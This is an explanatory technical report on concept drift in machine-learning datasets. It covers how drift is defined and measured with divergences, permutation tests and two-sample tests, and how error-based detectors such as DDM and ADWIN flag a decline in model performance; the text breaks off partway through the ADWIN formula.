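# Concept drift in machine-learning datasets: detecting change over time and testing whether performance decays

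## What concept drift is and what a dated dataset can show

Concept drift is change over time in the data that a machine-learning model learns from and is later applied to. Most of the models in question are classifiers, which take an input, such as an email, and return a label, such as "spam" or "legitimate". A training procedure derives a classifier's rules from past examples that people have labelled, so the classifier reflects the world as it was when those examples were collected. The data then changes as tastes shift, sensors age and seasons turn, and in some fields because an opponent is trying to get past the model.

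If every example in a dataset has a date, a researcher can check how much concept drift matters. They can compare examples from different years, or train a model on old examples and test it on newer ones.

### One joint distribution, two factorings

Write X for the input and Y for its label. The joint distribution P(X,Y) assigns a probability to every pairing of the two. For email, it gives the chance that the next message has a certain wording and is spam. Drift has occurred between times t and u if P_t(X,Y) ≠ P_u(X,Y). The joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

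P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

P(X) describes how often different inputs occur, regardless of label. P(Y|X) is the probability of each label given a particular input, which a classifier is trained to estimate. P(Y) is how common each label is. P(X|Y) is the distribution of inputs with a given label, such as the vocabulary of spam or of legitimate mail.

Input drift is a change in P(X), the distribution of inputs. Fawcett's *"In vivo" spam filtering* tracked the words in one person's spam through 2002. Terms typical of a scam about Nigerian bank accounts, such as "nigeria" and "lagos", surged in the eighteenth week, and "christmas" surged late in the year. Strictly, this is a change in P(X|Y), the wording of spam, but it also changes P(X) for incoming mail as a whole.

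Label drift is a change in P(Y). Fawcett compared the same spam with a second person's legitimate mail and estimated that the weekly share of spam ranged from about 0.67 to 0.99 over the year. In one month of a third person's mail, the daily share ranged from 0.32 to 0.9.

Conditional drift is change in P(Y|X), so that the same input should now get a different label. *A Systematic Study of Online Class Imbalance Learning with Concept Drift* (2017) points out that whether an email counts as spam depends partly on the user's interpretation. The same mortgage offer may be welcome to someone looking for a house and spam to that person a year later. Often the cause is something missing from the inputs. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler, 2022) gives the example of a model that predicts the Earth's temperature from place and date alone. Its predictions go wrong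 as the climate changes because none of its inputs reflect the change.

These kinds of drift usually occur together, partly because their probabilities are mathematically linked. Suppose half of all mail is spam, and the word "free" occurs in 20% of spam and 2% of legitimate mail. Then 11% of messages contain the word, and 91% of those are spam. If spam rises to 90% of mail and the wording of spam and legitimate mail stays the same, the word occurs in 18.2% of messages, and 98.9% of those are spam. The change in P(Y) has changed both P(X) and P(Y|X). *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) gives the general rule that P(Y) cannot change unless P(X) or P(Y|X) also changes. When P(X) changes but P(Y|X) stays fixed, the change is usually called covariate shift.

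### Rival names and the shapes drift takes

Authors use "concept drift" in a wide and a narrow sense. In the wide sense, which this report uses from here on, it means any change in P(X,Y). Webb and colleagues use the term this way, as does the more recent *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026). In the narrow sense, it means only conditional drift. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) use the narrow sense in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, as do Holzinger and Colletti (2026) in *Drift Happens*.

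Webb and colleagues cite earlier work that ranks changes in P(Y|X) as the most important to watch, because the model must then be updated to stay accurate. They also cite the reply that changes in P(X) matter too, because errors on a type of case count for more when it becomes more frequent. In *Learning under Concept Drift: A Review* (2020), Lu, Liu and colleagues chose the wide sense because the changes usually occur together and all carry information about the environment.

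Other terms are also used inconsistently. "Real drift" usually means conditional drift, and "virtual drift" means input drift, often with the added condition that P(Y|X) stays fixed. Bayram and colleagues found "concept shift" used both for conditional drift and for any sudden drift. They use "prior probability shift" for a change in P(Y), while Webb and colleagues list it as a common name for a change in P(Y|X). It is therefore safer to check a paper's formula than to rely on its terminology. Some authors also restrict drift to unforeseeable changes. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) treats the fact that summers are hot as part of the concept, not as drift. Under the wide definition, seasonal changes do count, and Webb and colleagues class them as cyclical drift.

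Drift also varies in how it unfolds over time. In sudden drift, one distribution replaces another at a single moment. *Learning under Concept Drift: an Overview* (Žliobaitė, 2010) gives the example of a news reader who gets an assignment on meat prices in New Zealand and immediately wants articles about them. In gradual drift, the old and new distributions are both active for a while, and the new one appears increasingly often. Webb and colleagues call this probabilistic drift and write the distribution during the transition as (1 − f) P_old + f P_new, with f rising from 0 to 1. Their example is a faulty sensor and its replacement, which alternate while engineers test the new one. Incremental drift passes through many intermediate states, each so close to the last that the change is noticeable only over a long period. In recurring drift, an earlier distribution returns, as when the word "christmas"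 becomes common again each December.

These shapes are idealisations, and authors distinguish gradual from incremental drift in different ways. Fawcett describes real spam as a combination of overlapping constant, periodic and episodic patterns.

The idea of concept drift comes from research on data streams, where a model has to keep up with new examples as they arrive. Lu and colleagues trace it to an early observation that what looks like noise at one time may be information at another. Researchers who worked with fixed collections studied the same mismatch between training and test data under the name "dataset shift". The two lines of research are easy to connect because Webb and colleagues define a stream as a dataset whose elements have time stamps. A labelled archive has an advantage over a live stream because its labels have already arrived, so a researcher can replay the data from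 any starting date.

### What a random split assumes

To measure how well a model performs, researchers test it on examples that were not used to train it. They usually split the dataset at random, which means shuffling it, training the model on most of it (the training set, perhaps 80%) and testing the model on the rest (the test set). In cross-validation, they divide the shuffled data into k equal parts, often five or ten, and train k models, each on all the parts but one. Each model is tested on the part left out of its training, and the k scores are averaged. This makes better use of a small dataset because every example is used for testing once.

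Both procedures assume that the examples are independent and identically distributed, meaning that each is drawn separately from the same unchanging distribution. *Evaluation for Regression Analyses on Evolving Data Streams* (2025) notes that drifting data often violate this assumption. When the assumption holds, the average penalty on the test set converges, as the set grows, to the expected loss E[ℓ(h,(X,Y))], where h is the model and ℓ is the penalty for one prediction. The model's expected loss in use is the same. Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2022) set out this standard argument in *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* and then let the distribution vary with time.

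If an email archive runs from 2015 to 2020, shuffling it before splitting makes the training and test sets both samples from the average of six years' distributions. The test score estimates how well the model handles that average, so it may be a poor guide to performance on mail from 2021 if there has been drift. Shuffling also means that a model tested on a message from March 2018 has been trained on mail from April 2018 and later, which a filter in real use could not have been. Holzinger and Colletti warn that ordinary held-out scores can look strong even when a model fails on future data. A time split avoids training on later mail by making every training example older than every test example, although a sound split requires more than sorting by date.

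### The scores

Most scores for a two-label task come from four counts. The positive label is the one of interest, such as spam, malware or disease. A true positive (TP) is a positive example the model flags, and a false negative (FN) is one it misses. A false positive (FP) is a negative example the model flags, and a true negative (TN) is one it does not flag.

*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) gives these counts by year for a model in actual use. The US Veterans Health Administration uses the model to estimate each patient's risk of hospitalisation or death within 90 days, and its developers trained it on records from 2016. If the 10% of patients with the highest risk scores are flagged, the 2016 scores gave 1.82% true positives, 8.17% false positives, 1.94% false negatives and 88.05% true negatives. The 2020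 scores gave 1.42%, 8.57%, 1.54% and 88.45%, respectively. The values below are calculated from these percentages.

| Score | Formula | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all examples | 89.9% | 89.9% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 18.2% | 14.2% |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 48.4% | 48.0% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 26.5% | 21.9% |
| False negative rate | FN / (TP + FN) | 51.6% | 52.0% |
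| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 8.5% | 8.8% |
| Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) | (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)] | 0.25 | 0.22 |

Precision is the share of flagged examples that are positive. Recall is the share of positive examples that the model flags, and the false negative rate is the share it misses. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and does not depend on the number of true negatives. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses the counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. It is the correlation between predictions and labels, and ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means the predictions are unrelated to the labels.

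Whether this model got worse depends on the metric. Accuracy did not change, but it is a weak test when positives are rare. A model that flagged nobody would have been right about 96.2% of patients in 2016. Precision and F1 each fell by more than four points, mostly because of label drift. The share of patients who were later hospitalised or died dropped from 3.76% to 2.97%, with most of the drop between the 2018 and 2019 scores. The model always flags a tenth of patients and its recall was nearly constant, so a smaller share of the patients it flagged were true positives.

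Unlike these scores, ROC-AUC does not depend on the threshold for flagging. Most classifiers give each example a number, and lowering the threshold on that number can raise both recall and the false positive rate. The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate over all thresholds, and ROC-AUC (also written AUROC) is the area under it. That area equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher number than a randomly chosen negative one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If the proportion of positives changes but the mix of examples within the positives and within the negatives does not, the expected ROC-AUC stays the same.

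### Have the data changed, and does the model get worse?

Data can change substantially without hurting a model's performance. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) tracked a classifier's performance for 14 chest conditions on 239,235 X-rays from a Canadian hospital system, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived. A statistical test on the images and the model's outputs detected the first wave of the pandemic, with some delay, but the average ROC-AUC across conditions stayed roughly level. An average can hide larger changes in individual conditions, however. When the researchers artificially altered the patient mix, scores for single conditions moved more than the averages did.

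In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) constructed a shift that could not affect a model's outputs. Their image classifier turns each X-ray into a long list of numbers, then computes its outputs from that list. They shifted the lists only in directions that the final step ignores. A monitor on these lists flagged the shift in all six trials, while the outputs stayed the same up to rounding error. The size of a change therefore doesn't show how much effect it has. Leest and colleagues make the same point about business data, where losing a whole group of columns may do little harm, while a slightly out-of-date value in another column may do a lot.

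A fixed model's expected loss is an average over P(X,Y), so it can't change unless that distribution does. A model can still get worse while its inputs look the same, because conditional drift can leave P(X) unchanged. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) explains that nobody can detect such a change without labels.

A measured score can also fall by chance. If a filter's true accuracy is 90% and each period has 200 test messages, the difference between two periods has a standard error of three percentage points. A three-point drop would therefore be unsurprising even without drift.

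Even a real fall in performance does not necessarily mean that the model is out of date. Hinder and colleagues show that the error of a fixed model can change while the best available model remains the same. In *Tracking Adaptation Time*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) raise the related possibility that the later data are harder. If more of the incoming mail is ambiguous, every filter makes more mistakes, and retraining may not help. A filter's error rate can also hold steady even though a newly trained filter would do better.

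## Measuring how far apart two periods of data are

Researchers can look for drift in a dated dataset by comparing two periods directly, without training a model for the task. They turn the data from each period into a probability distribution, compute the divergence between the two distributions, and compare it with what chance alone would give. A divergence is a number that is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

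### Choosing the periods and describing the data

The choice of periods can change the result a great deal. Suppose an archive holds the same amount of text from each of ten years, and in the last year new words replace the words that used to make up half of the text. On the Jensen–Shannon scale explained below, which runs from 0 to 1, the last year is 0.5 away from the nine before it. Comparing the older five years with the newer five gives only about 0.05, because four of the newer years are the same as the older ones. Comparing a December with a June mixes seasonal change with lasting change, so comparing the same months of different years is safer.

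Researchers usually describe a period of text by its token frequencies. A token is a word or, in program code, a name or symbol. They count each token in the period and divide by the total number of tokens. This discards word order.

Numerical data is usually described with a histogram of each feature, using the same bin edges in both periods. Michel and Parrend (2025), in *t − robust spaces with dynamic graphs metrics for mitigating concept drift*, did this for network traffic. They grouped each feature's values by distance from the median, then added up the absolute differences between each group's share at one time and its share at another. The result runs from 0, for identical histograms, to 2, for histograms that don't overlap.

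Histograms of single features can't show changes in how features occur together. Suppose that in 2019 half of all emails have both a link and an attachment, and the other half have neither. In 2020 half have only a link, and the other half have only an attachment. In both years half of emails have a link and half have an attachment, so the two histograms are unchanged, even though no email from 2020 has the same combination of these features as any email from 2019.

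A third option is to use a neural network to turn each document or image into an embedding, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, and compare the embeddings from the two periods. The result depends on which network is used. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) notes that the same kind of test can give different results in different embedding spaces.

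### The formulas, and what happens when a token is missing

Suppose a vocabulary has four tokens, whose shares are P = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0) in the older period and Q = (0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.2) in the newer one. The fourth token appears only in the newer period. In the table, p and q are one token's shares in the older and newer periods, Σ is the sum over all tokens, ln is the natural logarithm, and M is the average of P and Q.

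| Measure | Formula | Value for P and Q | Effect of a token absent from one period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P‖Q) | Σ p ln(p/q) | 0.250 from P to Q, infinite from Q to P | Infinite if the token is absent from the second distribution, nothing if it is absent from the first |
| Jeffreys divergence | KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P) = Σ (p − q) ln(p/q) | Infinite | Infinite |
| Population stability index (PSI) | Σ (p − q) ln(p/q), summed over bins | Infinite | Infinite if a bin is empty in one period |
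| Jensen–Shannon divergence | ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M) | 0.081 | Adds half the token's share times ln 2 |
| Hellinger distance | √(½ Σ (√p − √q)²) | 0.334 | Adds half the token's share under the outer root |
| Wasserstein distance | Sum of the gaps between cumulative shares, each times the distance to the next bin | 0.4 if the bins are one unit apart | Finite, and depends on how far the token is from the others |

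Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average of ln(p/q) over tokens drawn from P. Swapping P and Q can change the result, which in this example is 0.250 in one direction and infinite in the other. Jeffreys divergence is the sum of the two directions. It has no upper limit, and *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) reports values of up to 7.0 between years of Android apps. Lenders use the same sum, under the name population stability index (PSI), to check whether current applicants resemble the people whose records were used to build a credit-scoring model.

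Analysts replace zeros with a small number to avoid infinite values, and the Jeffreys divergence depends on which number they choose. It is about 1.15 if the zero in P becomes 0.001, and about 2.07 if the zero becomes 0.00001. In real text, many tokens occur in only one period, so this arbitrary choice can greatly affect the result.

Jensen–Shannon divergence is always finite because it compares each period with the average of the two, which contains every token found in either. It reaches its maximum of ln 2, or about 0.693, when the periods have no tokens in common. Gerlach, Font-Clos and Altmann (2015), in *Similarity of symbol frequency distributions with heavy tails*, interpret it as the average amount of information that one randomly chosen token provides about which of the two distributions it came from. Hellinger distance is also finite and runs from 0 to 1.

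Wasserstein distance, also called earth mover's distance, is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, where work is the share moved times the distance it travels. It therefore needs a distance between categories. If the four shares belong to bins at positions 1, 2, 3 and 4, the Wasserstein distance is 0.4. If the last bin is at position 10 instead, it rises to 1.6, while the other measures don't change. This helps with quantities such as file size, where a small move should count for less than a large one. Words have no such positions unless the researcher supplies them, for instance by measuring distances between word embeddings.

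### Three numbers from the same data

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares P and Q with their average, M = (0.45, 0.3, 0.15, 0.1). The divergence of P from M is 0.110 and that of Q from M is 0.051, which average to 0.081 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. With base-2 logarithms, the same divergence is 0.116 bits, out of a maximum of 1. The new token contributes 0.1 bits of that total.

Many researchers report the square root instead, which is 0.341 here. The square root is a metric because it obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that going from one distribution to another through a third is never shorter than going directly.

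The same data therefore give 0.081, 0.116 or 0.341, depending on the base of the logarithm and whether the square root is taken. A rule that raises an alarm above 0.2 would do so only for the square root, so a threshold can't be interpreted without knowing which convention it uses. Papers don't always state the convention. For example, *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (Croft, Babar and Kholoosi, 2023) states neither the base of the logarithm nor whether the root was taken.

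### How large a divergence chance produces

Two samples from the same source rarely have exactly the same token frequencies. A divergence can't be negative, so these random differences never cancel out, and the measured value is above zero on average even when the source hasn't changed.

For Jensen–Shannon divergence there is a simple approximation. If the source has K distinct tokens, and the two samples are equal in size and contain N tokens in total, then

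expected divergence ≈ (K − 1) / (2N) nats

The formula follows because 2N times the divergence has roughly a chi-square distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom, whose mean is K − 1. *Permutation Jensen-Shannon distance* (2022) cites earlier proofs of the chi-square result and of the decline in proportion to 1/N.

With K = 50,000 and N = 1,000,000, the expected divergence is 0.025 nats, or 0.036 bits. The Jensen–Shannon distance is the square root of the divergence, so a researcher working in bits could report a distance of 0.19 between two halves of a million-token collection that had not drifted.

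Unequal sample sizes raise the chance level further. For samples of n₁ and n₂ tokens, the approximation becomes (K − 1)/8 × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂). If the million tokens are split into 900,000 and 100,000, the expected value rises from 0.025 to 0.069 nats, mostly because of the smaller sample. Many archives grow each year, so the chance level falls over time. Drift can therefore appear to slow down in a series of raw year-to-year divergences when only the sample size has changed.

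The approximation assumes that every token appears many times in both samples. This assumption fails for natural language and program code, which contain a few very common tokens and many rare ones. A token that occurs once in the whole collection adds ln 2/N, or 0.69/N, to the divergence, compared with 0.5/N in the formula. A token counted in K that never appears adds nothing. K also grows as more text is read, because new words keep appearing. *Quantifying the Dissimilarity of Texts* (2023) therefore derives the bias from the vocabulary of the samples.

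Gerlach and colleagues measured the bias that comes from finite samples by drawing pairs of samples from a single distribution, so the true divergence was zero. They divided each measured divergence by its maximum to put it on a scale from 0 to 1. With about 100,000 tokens in each sample, the average result was about 0.001 for a distribution with few rare symbols and about 0.1 for English word frequencies. More data reduces the bias only slowly. For one steep but realistic-looking curve of word frequencies, in which the r-th most common word has a frequency proportional to 1/r^1.5, halving the bias takes eight times as many tokens. Three more elaborate estimators reduced the bias, but in general it still shrank at the same slow rate.

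Even the Google Books word counts, with about a billion tokens a year, were too small to eliminate the problem. When Gerlach and colleagues compared English from 1850, 1900 and 1950, chance accounted for about 10% of the measured Jensen–Shannon divergence. They recommend a related measure, equal to a quarter of Σ (p − q)², because its bias does fall in proportion to 1/N. However, this measure gives more weight to common words, which can change the conclusion. English changed less between 1850 and 1900 than between 1900 and 1950 according to Jensen–Shannon divergence, but more according to the alternative measure.

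The PSI has the same difficulty, but it is easier to overlook because people use the PSI with a fixed threshold. A common rule of thumb treats a PSI of 0.25 or more as a substantial change. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) cites work showing that the right cut-off depends on the sample size and the number of bins. *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022) uses the underlying result that, without drift, the PSI divided by (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) roughly follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of bins. With ten bins and 100 examples per period, chance alone would push the PSI past 0.25 almost one time in five. With 100,000 examples per period, a PSI above about 0.0003 would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the 0.25 rule would miss all but very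 large changes.

### Estimating the chance level by shuffling

Since the formulas are unreliable for text, it is better to estimate the chance level from the data with a permutation test. For a collection of dated documents, the steps are as follows:

1. Compute the divergence between the older and the newer documents.
2. Pool all the documents and ignore their dates.
3. Draw as many documents at random as the older period had, and treat the rest as the newer period.
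4. Compute the divergence between these two artificial periods.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, perhaps 999 times.

The average of the 999 shuffled values is the chance level. The p-value is the share of all 1,000 values, including the real divergence, that are at least as large as the real divergence. If only the real divergence is that large, the p-value is 0.001. By convention, researchers reject the hypothesis of no change when the p-value is below 0.05. *Language Model Evaluation Beyond Perplexity* (2021) gives an exact version that uses every possible regrouping, but this is practical only for small samples, because even twenty documents can be divided into two groups of ten in 184,756 ways.

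The test must shuffle whole documents because tokens within a document are not independent. *Variation of word frequencies in Russian literary texts* (2015) describes what linguists call burstiness, in which a rare word that has occurred once in a document is likely to occur there again. Suppose one newer email is a long story about Lagos that uses the name 200 times, and no other email mentions it. Shuffling individual tokens would put about 100 of the 200 in each artificial period, give or take 7, so the real split of 200 to 0 would look like overwhelming evidence of drift. Shuffling whole emails always puts all 200 in the same period, so the real split would not look unusual. This is the correct result, because one unusual email is weak evidence about the period it came from.

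*Assessing Keyness using Permutation Tests* (2023) makes this case for comparing collections of text, such as one newspaper's articles from different years. It also specifies that the documents should be independent of each other and comparable in size and type. If articles became much longer between the two periods, for example, the test might detect the change in length.

Sometimes even a document is too small a unit to shuffle. Functions from one software project share names and style, so a researcher who shuffles functions can mistake the arrival of a new project for a change in programming generally. Shuffling whole projects avoids this, but having few projects limits how strong the evidence can be. Three older and three newer projects can be grouped in only 20 ways. A symmetrical measure gives the same value when the two periods are swapped, so the p-value can never be below 0.1. If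 the same projects appear in both periods, the researcher can instead swap the older and newer parts of randomly chosen projects.

In their study of English, Gerlach and colleagues computed a baseline by drawing individual tokens from the combined text of two years. This baseline accounts for sample size but not for burstiness, the tendency of a word to recur in a text once it has appeared, so the true chance level was probably higher than their 10%.

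A small p-value doesn't mean a large change. Suppose a word occurs in 1% of older emails and 1.01% of newer ones. With a million emails per period, the difference could easily be due to chance. With 100 million per period, it is about seven standard errors and the p-value is practically zero, although the change is the same size and would affect no spam filter. Large datasets nearly always differ in some way, and a large enough sample will show it.

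*Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) instead tests whether the distance between two distributions exceeds a tolerance that the researcher sets in advance. The researcher must still decide how much change is acceptable, because no divergence formula can determine that.

### Tests for data with many dimensions

Histograms are impractical for embeddings and images. A histogram with ten bins for each of 100 features would have 10¹⁰⁰ cells, almost all of them empty. Researchers mostly use one of three approaches instead.

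The simplest method tests each feature separately with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which measures the largest vertical gap between the two periods' cumulative distributions and converts it to a p-value. With many features, some p-values will be small by chance, so the researcher applies the Bonferroni correction, dividing the usual 0.05 threshold by the number of features. For an image of 784 pixels, the threshold becomes about 0.00006. Testing features separately can't detect a change in how they relate to one another.

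Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole examples. It relies on a kernel, a function k that gives the similarity of two examples. A common choice is near 1 for examples that are close together and near 0 for those far apart. With m older examples x and n newer examples y, the estimate is

MMD² = [1/(m(m − 1))] Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1/(n(n − 1))] Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2/(mn)] Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

where the first two sums leave out the similarity of an example to itself. In words, this is the average similarity among older examples, plus the average similarity among newer ones, minus twice the average similarity between the periods. If those averages are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, MMD² is 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.3. If the periods are alike, an older example is as similar to newer examples as to other older ones, and the result is close to zero. For suitable kernels, the true MMD is zero only when the distributions are identical.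 A permutation test supplies the p-value.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) uses both approaches to monitor a deployed classifier, applying a KS test to its output scores and MMD to its embeddings. MMD can detect a shift in the embeddings even when the overall distribution of scores has not changed.

The main drawback of MMD is the amount of computation it needs, because it compares every pair of examples. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* notes that the computation in a permutation test grows with the square of the number of examples, and proposes calculating distances on smaller batches. In its simulations with 5,000 examples, MMD performed better with large batches, while Wasserstein distance and Kullback–Leibler divergence performed better when the batch size was closer to the number of batches. MMD values also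 need careful interpretation, because *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* shows that two pairs of distributions can have the same MMD even though one pair is easier to tell apart from a sample of 50.

The third approach is to train a classifier to tell old examples from new ones. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) presented it as a simple and little-explored way to compare two samples. The researcher labels older examples 0 and newer examples 1, trains a classifier on half of them, and tests its accuracy on the other half. If the periods are alike and equally represented, the classifier can only guess and will be right about 50% of the time. With 1,000 test examples, an accuracy above about 53% would be significant at the 5% level.

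This accuracy is itself a kind of divergence. In the four-token example, someone who sees a single token does best by answering "new" for the fourth token, "old" for the first and third, and guessing on the second, which is right 60% of the time. In general, the best possible accuracy is a half plus a quarter of the summed absolute differences, which here is 0.5 + 0.4/4 = 0.6.

A classifier can also show which examples look most typical of the new period, which helps a researcher find out what changed. But it will use any difference between the periods, including a date in a file header or a new version number. If functions from one project are in both halves of the data, it may learn to recognise the project. As with the permutation test, the remedy is to keep whole documents or projects together.

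More recent methods combine elements of the second and third approaches. *A Unified Data Representation Learning for Non-parametric Two-sample Testing* (2024) describes tests that use a neural network to learn the kernel from the data, and others that train a classifier and then apply MMD to its internal representations.

### How the tests compare

In the best-known comparison, *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) altered images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10) in ten ways. They added noise, rotated and shifted images, removed examples of one class, and made tiny adversarial changes designed to fool a classifier. They varied the strength of most changes and applied them to 10%, 50% or 100% of the images. The table gives the share of these shifts that each method detected, by the number of images available from the altered set.

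| Method | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on the outputs of a digit or object classifier | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| KS tests on raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD on the outputs of an untrained neural network | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| MMD on raw pixels | 14% | 28% | 55% | not run |
| Classifier trained to tell old from new | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

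The researchers were surprised that separate KS tests did about as well as MMD despite the severe Bonferroni correction. How they represented the images mattered at least as much as which test they used. They got the best results from the outputs of a classifier already trained for the ordinary task, which is convenient because such a classifier usually exists. The old-versus-new classifier was weak with 100 images or fewer, probably because it needs half of them for training.

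These averages cover very different cases. Once it had 20 images, the best method always detected a set containing only zeros or only one kind of object. It detected faint noise only 10% of the time, even with 10,000 images. The shifts were also artificial, so the ranking may not hold for text or for slow changes over years.

Two of their results involved real but harmless differences. COIL-100 contains images of objects photographed from all sides. When older images came from one half of the rotation and newer images from the other, the tests flagged the difference, but a classifier trained on the first half was just as accurate on the second. The tests also flagged a difference between MNIST's standard training and test sets, which researchers had taken to be a random split. The training sixes lean slightly further to the right, and a KS test on the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰.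 This difference also appeared harmless.

Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, repeated part of this experiment and got detection rates that differed from the originals by an average of three to five percentage points. They then tried the tests on five families of artificial data streams in which the inputs kept the same distribution and only the labelling rule changed. Chi-square tests, the PSI, and Kullback–Leibler and Jensen–Shannon divergence, each applied to single features, missed the change in four of the families and detected it in the fifth only because of a quirk in how the generator coded the labels. MMD detected the change in all five, but Pullu and colleagues had included the label as an extra column, so the data it compared contained the change.

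Their largest experiment used a table of 137.5 million rows from the online retailer Trendyol. They added an artificial label, changed the rule behind it partway through, and compared successive blocks of rows with a fixed reference set. An approximate form of MMD, which avoids comparing every pair of rows, worked best. When the change had flipped between 5% and 10% of the labels, this method raised an alarm in 80.4% of affected blocks and 3.2% of unaffected blocks. When the change had flipped fewer than 0.6% of the labels, the method raised no alarms in affected blocks.

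Three other tests, including exact MMD and the KS tests, raised an alarm for nearly every block, whether or not anything had changed. Pullu and colleagues traced the KS failure to two columns of identification numbers. The reference rows and the later blocks came from different parts of the table, so they contained different identifiers. The resulting gap was more than three times the gap in the label column. A test that always raises an alarm detects 100% of real changes, so a detection rate is informative only alongside the false alarm rate.

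The approximate MMD had an advantage over the others because Pullu and colleagues set its threshold using blocks from before the change. Some of those blocks also counted towards its false alarm rate, which may make that rate slightly too low. The new labelling rule produced about twice as many positive labels as the old one, so the test may have detected label drift. The experiment can't show how well the test would detect a change in P(Y|X) that didn't change the share of positives.

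### Two constructed cases

The divergence between two periods' inputs can be zero even when a model's accuracy collapses. In an extreme example, half of all emails contain the word "lottery" and are spam, and the other half contain "meeting" and are legitimate. A filter learns this perfectly. Then every label flips because the user now wants the lottery emails and regards the meeting emails as spam. The filter's accuracy falls from 100% to 0%. The inputs have not changed, so their true divergence is zero by every formula in this section, and a measured value would stay around the chance level. The share of spam is also unchanged. The change appears only if the researcher obtains new labels and compares pairs of word and label. No pair occurs in both periods, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the joint distributions is 1 bit, the maximum.

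In the second example the labels stay the same, but each email has ten tokens. One is "lottery" or "meeting", and the other nine are filler, such as the names of formatting styles. A software update renames all the filler. Gerlach and colleagues show that when tokens are replaced like this, the Jensen–Shannon divergence in bits equals the share of the text that was replaced, which here is 0.9. A classifier trained to tell old emails from new ones would be right every time. The spam filter still gets every email right if it looks only at "lottery" and "meeting". A filter that also relied on some of the filler could start making mistakes after the same update, and the divergence would still be 0.9 bits.

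## Detecting drift from labels and prediction errors

When labels are available, a researcher can monitor a model's errors instead of its inputs. In the lottery example, the change would show up immediately in the errors. An error-based detector takes a time-ordered sequence of 0s for correct predictions and 1s for wrong ones, and raises an alarm when the 1s become noticeably more frequent.

The sequence of prediction errors usually comes from test-then-train evaluation, also called prequential evaluation. The model predicts the label of the next example. When the true label arrives, the evaluator records whether the prediction was wrong before the model trains on the example.

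Averaging performance over the whole history can hide a recent decline. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) describes the two usual remedies. A sliding window counts only the most recent examples. A fading average multiplies the weight of every older example by a factor α whenever a new one arrives. With α = 0.99, the average effectively covers roughly the last 1/(1 − α) = 100 examples.

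### The Drift Detection Method

Gama and colleagues published the Drift Detection Method (DDM) in 2004. Let p be the share of the first i examples that the model got wrong. If errors are independent and equally likely throughout, the standard deviation of p is

s = √(p(1 − p)/i)

While the data are stable, p should fall or level off as the model learns, and s shrinks as i grows. DDM stores p_min and s_min, the values at the moment when p + s was lowest, and compares the current p + s with two levels:

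- Warning: p + s ≥ p_min + 2 s_min
- Alarm: p + s ≥ p_min + 3 s_min

After a warning, the system starts saving examples. After an alarm, it discards the model, trains a new one on the saved examples and restarts the counts.

Suppose a spam filter reaches its lowest p + s at i = 1,000, with p_min = 0.10. Then s_min = √(0.1 × 0.9/1,000) = 0.0095, so the warning level is 0.119 and the alarm level is 0.128. If the filter then starts getting 30% of messages wrong, and the errors come at exactly that rate, the warning comes after about 49 more messages and the alarm after about 104. At the alarm, p is only 0.119 because it averages all 1,104 messages.

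This averaging makes DDM slow to detect drift after a long stable period. If the filter had handled 10,000 messages at a 10% error rate before the same jump, DDM would have taken about 308 messages to raise the alarm.

Even with a threshold of three standard deviations, false alarms can add up because the detector checks after every example. Prati and de Faria measured this for their own detector, using a threshold that a stable stream should exceed at only 0.27% of individual checks. Between 8% and 68% of stable runs of 1,000 to 3,000 examples had at least one false alarm, depending on how quickly the averages faded. They then set their thresholds by simulation so that only 5% of stable runs would have one.

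### ADWIN

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, is a 2007 method by Bifet and Gavaldà. It keeps a window of recent errors and tries many ways of cutting it into an older part with n₀ examples and a newer part with n₁. It drops the older part if the two error rates differ by at least

ε = √(½ (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) ln(4n/δ))

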